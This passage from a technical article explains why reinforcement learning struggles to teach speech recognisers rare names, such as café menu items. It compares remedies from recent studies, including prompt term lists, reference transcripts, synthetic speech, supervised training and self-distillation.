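| Latte | 49.5% | 49.9995% | 33% |
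| Cappuccino | 49.5% | 49.9995% | 66% |
| Matcha | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the true shares | | 0.059 | 0.058 |

The two models have almost the same KL divergence from the true shares, but the first produces "matcha" once in 100,000 draws on average, and the second once in 100. Reinforcement learning would probably reward "matcha" early in the second model and might never reward it in the first.

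*The Coverage Principle* replaces the average with a measure called the coverage profile:

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Here π is the distribution of the training data, π̂ is the model, and y is a response drawn from π. The profile gives the share of these responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under π. For N = 1,000, it is 1% for the first model in the table and 0% for the second. In experiments on graph problems, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted success better than KL divergence did when the model had many attempts.

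The paper's main result is more encouraging. It proves that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster with more data than the average prediction error does. But this guarantee concerns the share of responses covered, so a model can satisfy it and still miss a particular rare name. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.1% and the training data contain 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the outcome never appears, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The KL divergence becomes infinite, while the coverage profile worsens by only 0.1 percentage points. A real language model would give the outcome a small positive probability, but perhaps too small to matter in training.

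### When a poor start leads to the wrong strategy

Low coverage can also cause problems after the model has produced the right output. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved this with a very small example in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* The input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model appends two digits, each also 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice is always correct. Writing 2 twice is correct only when the input is 1, and mixed answers are always wrong.

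Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, whatever the input. After a first digit of 1, it succeeds if the second is also 1, which has probability p. After a first digit of 2, it succeeds if the second is also 2 and the input happens to be 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Training makes 1 more likely only if

p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3

Barzilai and colleagues call the ratio of these two success rates the task-advantage ratio. They prove that if p starts above 1/3, training reaches 100% success. If p starts below 1/3, the model settles on writing 2 twice and its success rate stays at 50%.

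More sampling would not help, because the proof assumes unlimited samples per update. At p = 0.3, the model writes the right answer in 9% of samples and is rewarded each time. It still learns to stop writing that answer, because a first digit of 2 leads to a reward more often. GRPO would reduce this problem but not remove it. For large groups, its division by the standard deviation of each input's rewards lowers the threshold in this example from 1/3 to 1/4.

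The example is artificial in an important way because its model cannot base its choice on the input, whereas a real model could learn to write 2 twice only after an input of 1. But a recogniser could face a similar choice. It is rewarded for following the sound of an unfamiliar name for one word piece only if it also gets the remaining pieces right, while writing a familiar phrase is correct for many other orders.

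Barzilai and colleagues also prove that training finds the right strategy if the right choice at every step always improves the chance of success. Their upper limit on the number of updates this takes grows with the square of the number of steps. When the right choice starts out with a low probability p, the limit also grows roughly with 1/p², so a starting probability ten times lower raises it about a hundredfold.

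Checking the steps as well as the answer reduces the risk of rewarding a wrong method. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue added such checks to the reward, first-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4–5%. They could check the steps because they had generated every problem with a program that also gave them each correct step.

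## Adapting a model to a domain whose names it does not produce

Few developers can change how often a name appeared in pre-training. If a recogniser's samples do not contain the names of a new domain, the developer can add those names later through a list of terms, transcripts or new recordings. A list is usually the easiest to obtain. A café chain, for example, has a menu even if nobody has transcribed its customers' orders.

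### Putting the name in the input

Many recent speech recognisers contain a language model that takes written instructions along with the audio, so a developer can put the menu in the prompt. This may make a name that had a probability of 0.001 fairly likely, so that it appears among the samples and training can reward it.

Long lists can make recognition worse, though. *RLBR* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts speech, on audiobook recordings. Each list contained the rare words spoken in the recording plus irrelevant words, or distractors. The model's error rate on the rare words was 7.44% without a list and 5.89% with 100 distractors, but 37.87% with 500 and 86.44% with 1,000. Supervised fine-tuning on examples with lists lowered the error rates with 100, 500 and 1,000 distractors to 1.06%, 1.70% and 2.38%.

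Another solution is to keep the list short. Kong, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 600,000 medical and media terms from the web. They generated synthetic speech for each term, ran their recogniser on it, and dropped the terms it already recognised reliably, leaving 98,000. A separate network, the retriever, turns the audio and every term into vectors and picks the terms whose vectors are most similar to the audio's. The recogniser then receives those few terms in its prompt.

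They trained the recogniser to use these prompts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, using six samples per recording. One part of the reward was 1 if a listed term appeared in both the sample and the correct transcript, or in neither, and 0 otherwise. The other part was 1 minus the word error rate. About half of the training lists lacked the right term, so the recogniser could not succeed by simply copying terms from the list. The table gives the percentage of annotated terms missing from the recogniser's transcripts.

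| Terms in the prompt | Media | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.63 | 23.31 |
| Two retrieved terms | 11.99 | 15.89 |
| Ten retrieved terms | 15.21 | 15.89 |
| Two retrieved terms, after GRPO | 8.29 | 11.24 |

When the retriever returned ten terms instead of two, it found the right media term 94% of the time instead of 89%, but the recogniser made more errors because it also received more distractors. GRPO then reduced the errors by about 30% in both domains without reducing accuracy on general speech.

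These results are less informative about names that the recogniser never produces, because it already wrote about 77% of the terms correctly without a list, even though Kong and colleagues had drawn the test recordings mainly from known failures. They also did not test the recogniser without a list after GRPO, so the gain may come entirely from better use of the prompt. Ren and colleagues did run this test on their own model. Training taught it to use lists, but its error rate on rare words without one rose from 7.49% before reinforcement learning to 7.82% afterwards.

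A developer who relies on a list must therefore keep supplying it, but updating it is easy because a new drink needs only a new entry and no further training. Some methods leave the recogniser's own parameters fixed. *BaLEEN* (Taguchi, Kubo and Charakorn, 2026) converts the list into vectors and adds them to the recogniser's internal states. *COALA* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores how well each listed name matches parts of the audio, which helps to pick the right names from a long list when a recording contains several.

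### Putting the correct transcript among the samples

If the developer has transcripts, training can use them to make up for what the samples lack. An early version only changed the weights of candidates that the recogniser had already found. Peyser, Sainath and Pundak (2020), in *Improving Proper Noun Recognition in End-to-End ASR*, started from minimum word error rate training, which shifts probability towards candidates with fewer errors than average. (*Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) notes that GRPO with word error rate as the reward is closely related.) For audio x and candidates y, their loss was

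L = Σ_y P(y|x) · W(y) · C(y)

where W(y) is the candidate's number of word errors minus the average over all candidates. C(y) equals λ if the candidate misses a proper noun in the correct transcript, and 1 otherwise. With λ = 3, the word error rate fell from 22.7% to 22.1% on contact names, from 11.0% to 10.7% on songs and from 7.5% to 7.1% on apps. With λ = 100 it rose on all the test sets, probably because the other errors then counted for too little.

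The small gains are unsurprising, because Peyser and colleagues applied this loss to the second pass of their recogniser, which only chose among candidates from the first. A name missing from those candidates could not appear in the output, whatever the value of λ. They also pointed out that the candidates used in such training need not come from the model being trained, so they added wrong candidates in which a similar-sounding phrase replaced the name. This reduced the error rate on songs to 10.2%, but the improvement came from common words.

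Ren and colleagues added the correct transcript instead. Their method, RLBR, draws eight transcripts of each recording at a temperature of 1.2 and puts the human transcript into the group as a ninth. The reward for each is

r = −(E + λ · E_b)

where E is the number of edits needed to correct the whole transcript and E_b the number needed to correct the listed words.

Including the reference as a ninth transcript matters most when the eight sampled transcripts are all wrong. With a right-or-wrong reward, ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from those eight. With the reference included, its advantage is √8, or about +2.8, and each wrong transcript's is about −0.35. The reference has less effect as the model improves. Its advantage is about +0.9 if four of the eight samples are correct, and zero if all eight are.

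Ren and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method on the easier of their two test sets, with λ = 1. The table gives error rates on the listed words. The marks in the second row are special symbols placed around those words to help the reward function find them.

| Training | 100 distractors | 500 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No marks, no reference | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| Marks, no reference | 0.72 | 1.36 |
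| Marks, no reference, edits counted by letter | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Marks and reference | 0.69 | 1.22 |

Adding the reference reduced errors by 4% with 100 distractors and by 10% with 500, much less than the marks did. The model got about 98% or 99% of listed words right before reinforcement learning, so most groups probably contained the right words without the reference. The larger gain on the harder lists fits this explanation, though differences this small could also be chance. A better test would measure the effect only on recordings where all eight samples missed the name.

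The full method, with λ = 5, reduced the error rate from 1.06% to 0.59% with 100 distractors and from 1.70% to 1.09% with 500. All of these figures depend on the right words being on the list, which a real retriever cannot guarantee.

### Correcting for samples the model did not draw

The REINFORCE formula assumes that the model drew every sample itself. For an output y from another source, the standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies the output's term in the update by

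w = π(y) / q(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of the output and q(y) the source's. On average, the update is then what it would have been if the model had drawn the outputs. But nobody knows the probability with which a human transcriber would write a given sentence.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, faced the same problem when they added solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to a smaller model's own attempts. They set q to 1 for every token, so that w is simply the smaller model's probability of the token. This brings back the weak push on rare items, because a token with a probability of 0.001 counts only a thousandth as much as it would without the correction. They therefore replaced w with w/(w + 0.1), which changes the weight on the gradient ∇ log π from π to

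0.1 · π / (π + 0.1)²

| Probability of the token | Weight with w | Weight with w/(w + 0.1) | Weight with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |

The change makes the push on the rarest token about ten times as strong and weakens the push on tokens that are already likely. This had a clear effect in practice. With plain w, the model improved quickly at first but later lost its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues found that training with plain w had mostly reinforced the parts of the outside solutions that the model was already likely to write.

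LUFFY trains a model on groups of one outside solution and seven of the model's own. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward collapsed to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests with LUFFY, compared with 45.5% after training on eight solutions of its own. So a single outside solution per group can be enough to start learning where the model's own samples give no signal.

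Ren and colleagues describe no such correction for RLBR. If they treat the reference transcript like any other sample, it has a weight of 1 on the first step, and it contributes the supervised fine-tuning update multiplied by its advantage. This gives a biased estimate of the reinforcement learning gradient, but the bias may do little harm here because a recording usually has only one correct transcript, so copying it does not make other good answers less likely.

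### Making new recordings from text

A developer with text from the domain but no recordings can have a speech synthesiser read the text aloud. Every synthetic recording comes with a correct transcript, and the developer can make as many recordings of a rare name as they need for training.

In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) adapted a speech recogniser trained on audiobooks to telephone calls with a bank. They synthesised 54 hours of speech and added room echoes to make it more realistic. They used GRPO, sampling four transcripts of each recording and rewarding low word error rates. The table gives errors on real calls as a percentage of the words spoken.

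| Training on synthetic speech | All errors | Inserted words | Missing words | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.44 | 42.18 | 5.68 | 18.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.71 | 24.79 | 2.55 | 9.37 |
| GRPO | 22.09 | 8.39 | 5.15 | 8.56 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 20.21 | 8.60 | 3.66 | 7.95 |

GRPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning comes almost entirely from inserting fewer words. The fine-tuned recogniser often kept writing after the speaker had stopped, sometimes for dozens of words, and GRPO largely fixed this. A misheard name usually counts as a wrong word, and the two methods' rates of wrong words differed by less than one percentage point. Kumar and colleagues do not report errors on rare terms, and GRPO may not have reduced those errors at all.

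Shivakumar and colleagues found similar results on meetings. When they adapted a recogniser to recordings from headset microphones, the word error rate was 19.17% after supervised fine-tuning and 15.55% after GRPO. They do not break these figures down by type of error, but they do for a recogniser that had GRPO training only on other speech. On the same meetings, its inserted words fell from 38.4% to 2.8%, while its substituted words fell only from 7.3% to 6.3%.

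Synthetic speech may still teach names through supervised training. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning cut the share of wrong words from 18.59% to 9.37%. Some of the corrected words may have been banking terms, and others may have been ordinary words that the recogniser had got wrong because it had not been trained on phone calls. Measuring errors separately for terms that were rare in the audiobooks would show whether the recogniser had learned them.

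The experiment was also easier than many real cases because the synthetic recordings used the transcripts of real calls with the bank, which matched the domain very closely. Supervised fine-tuning on the 54 hours of real calls reached an error rate of 10.27%, about half that of the best synthetic-only training. Adding 5 hours of real speech to the synthetic speech under GRPO made up much of the difference, lowering the error rate from 22.09% to 15.51%.

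The synthesiser may also mispronounce names. If it reads a foreign name by English spelling rules, the recogniser learns to associate the name with a pronunciation that no customer uses.

### Supervised training before or alongside reinforcement learning

Supervised training does not need the model to produce a name first, so rarity slows it far less. In the earlier softmax example, one supervised step on an item with a probability of 0.001 has about the same effect as 1,000 reinforcement learning draws. If a developer replaced 1% of the draws with such steps, they would affect the item about ten times as much as the remaining draws combined.

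Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Few-Shot Text Generation Adaptation*, designed a method for training a text generator to write reviews of a new type of product from only 5 or 10 examples. At each step, the method randomly chooses between a reinforcement learning update, with a classifier as the grader, and a supervised update on the examples. They argue that a reward cannot replace the examples because "knowledge based on new vocabulary cannot be learned indirectly".

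The argument is strongest for a generator that picks whole words from a fixed dictionary, because no reward can make it produce a word that isn't in the dictionary. A speech recogniser receives the name as audio and can spell it from word pieces, so for a recogniser the argument holds mainly for irregular spellings such as "Kwik".

The combined method did better than either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning alone across five types of product. But Cheng and colleagues compared the quality of whole reviews, so their result is only weak evidence about new words.

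Mixing the two kinds of training can also go wrong. Yan and colleagues tried several ways of using DeepSeek-R1's solutions:

| Training | Average on six mathematics tests | Hours on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 24 |
| Supervised loss added to reinforcement learning | 40.1 | 133 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 130 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 77 |

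Adding a supervised loss gave the worst result and used the most compute, partly because the model imitated DeepSeek-R1's long solutions too rigidly and its own outputs became very long. Transcripts should avoid this problem because the recording determines their length. In speech, starting with supervised training seems safest, and Kong, Ren and Kumar and their respective colleagues all did so in their best systems.

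Too much supervised training can still hurt. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that when a recogniser had already had supervised training, one more supervised pass over 15,285 recordings made it worse, while GRPO on the same recordings reduced letter errors by 5.8% and word errors by 1.8%. In some cases, GRPO replaced an unrelated word with one that sounded more like the recording but was still wrong.

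Supervised training can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the new names. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, taught a small reasoning model 1,125 facts about invented entities, each in eight phrasings. Supervised fine-tuning taught it nearly all of them but made it worse at mathematics. Their remedy, which they call grafting, trains an earlier copy of the model on the new facts and adds the resulting change in parameters to the finished model:

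θ_new = θ_finished + s · (θ_early, trained − θ_early)

The scale s is at most 1, and the method leaves out the small part of the change that would most disturb existing abilities. The grafted model answered about 99.5% of new phrasings correctly and did as well at mathematics as before. The method needs access to an earlier copy of the model, which many developers adapting a commercial recogniser do not have.

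The eight phrasings also add to the work required. *MixSD* (2026) notes that supervised training often needs many variations of a fact before a model learns it reliably. By analogy, a recogniser may need each name in several sentences and voices.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Sometimes a developer has the final answer to a reasoning problem but no worked solution. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer. When the model fails, STaR gives it the answer as a hint, prompts it for reasoning that leads there, and then trains it to produce that reasoning without the hint. A newer method, Pedagogical RL, shows a copy of the model the reference solution and rewards that copy for writing reasoning that the ordinary model can learn from.

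Such hints help when the model knows the goal but not the steps to reach it. A drink's name has no steps to work out, so a hint that contains the name gives the whole answer. The idea of learning from a better-informed copy of the model can still apply to names.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a correct answer or a relevant text. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. The student does not have to sample the right name for this to work. If the teacher gives the name's first token a high probability, the student's probability of that token rises even if the student wrote something else. Once the student begins to write the first token, training can raise the probability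 of the second in the same way.

Minimising the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, can raise a rare token's score much faster than minimising the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.001, the teacher gives it 0.9, and both give the rest to the same wrong token. The forward version pushes the right token's score up by 0.9 − 0.001, or about 0.9, while the reverse version pushes it up by only about 0.009. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory favours the reverse version, but they found that the forward one worked best.

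They tested the method on natural disasters that happened after their 7-billion-parameter model's training data ended. Before it was trained with the method, the model answered none of the questions correctly.

| Training | Direct questions | Questions that use the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
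| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation nearly matched a model with the article in its prompt, so it moved most of that information into the parameters. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and about four times as long. The trained model also had odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

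Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan found the opposite ranking with their invented facts. Self-distillation preserved the model's old abilities but taught it fewer facts than supervised fine-tuning did. Model size may explain much of the disagreement, because the teacher has to make good use of the text it is given. Wu and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues also found that self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning on science questions when the model had 3 billion parameters. In both studies, the forward KL divergence worked better than the reverse.

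Results from mathematics are harder to apply to names. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that a teacher with a worked solution to an unrelated problem helped the student more than a teacher with only the correct answer, so part of the benefit must come from something other than information about the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, calls the final answer alone the riskiest thing to show the teacher. Neither finding accounts for the result on the disaster questions, which the student could not have answered without the facts.

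For speech, the teacher could be given both the recording and the menu, while the student gets only the recording. The student might then learn the names well enough to recognise them without the menu. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tried this, so how well it would work is unknown.

### Sorting a list of 100 terms

The right method for a name depends on how often the recogniser already produces it. Suppose a café chain has 100 important terms. The developer collects five recordings of each, in different sentences and voices, using synthetic speech where real recordings are missing. The developer first runs greedy decoding to find the terms that the recogniser writes correctly in all five recordings. For each remaining term, the developer samples 64 independent transcripts per recording, at temperature 1 with no top-k or top-p limit, and counts how many of the 320 contain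 the term in the right place. Doing this for all 100 terms would take only 32,000 transcripts.

Terms with no hits need one more test. The developer puts the full list of 100 terms in the prompt and samples again. If a term now appears, the recogniser can connect its spelling with its sound and only needs the term to be listed in the prompt. The term counts in the table are invented.

| Result | Terms | Chance of a hit in a group of 8 | Method |
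|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct with greedy decoding | 52 | – | No training, but regular checks |
| 32 or more hits in 320 | 21 | 57% or more | GRPO on the recogniser's own samples |
| 1 to 31 hits | 15 | about 2% to 56% | GRPO with the correct transcript in the group |
| No hits, but hits with the list | 8 | at most about 7% | The list in the prompt, or self-distillation from it |
| No hits even with the list | 4 | at most about 7% | Supervised training on varied recordings |

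The boundaries are rough because a term with a true probability of 1% has a 4% chance of getting no hits in 320 draws, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a 73% chance. An average over five recordings can also mislead. If a term appears in nearly every transcript of two recordings and in none of the other three, the cause is more likely to be noise or an accent than the name itself.

Because the developer knows the correct transcripts, they can also use a more precise test than sampling. They can feed the recogniser the correct words up to the name and read off the probability of each of the name's pieces. If the three pieces of a name have probabilities of 0.6, 0.0002 and 0.9, the whole name has a probability of about 0.0001 and will almost certainly get no hits, but only the second piece has a low probability. This test also distinguishes a name with a probability of one in 10,000 from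 a name with a probability of one in a billion, which 320 draws cannot do. If the recogniser gives a name a reasonable probability but never outputs it, the problem is probably in its search settings, and changing those takes less work than any training.

The method also depends on what data the developer has. The 15 terms with few hits need correct transcripts, which synthetic recordings provide automatically. A developer with only untranscribed recordings, as in Ling and Ye's case, can put the list in the prompt while drawing samples and also give it to the grader. The grader can then reward the right spelling when it appears, though it still cannot check the audio to confirm that the customer said that name.

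To test whether training on some names helps with others, the developer can leave out half of the terms in each class at first. If the omitted terms also get more hits afterwards, they may need less work. The tests after training should use new recordings, with and without the list. They should also include orders that contain none of the terms, because otherwise a recogniser that always transcribes "mocha" as "matcha" could appear to have improved. Sorting the terms again after each round of training is worthwhile because some will have moved up a class. A term that had no hits at the start may need a correct transcript only until it begins to appear in the recogniser's own samples.
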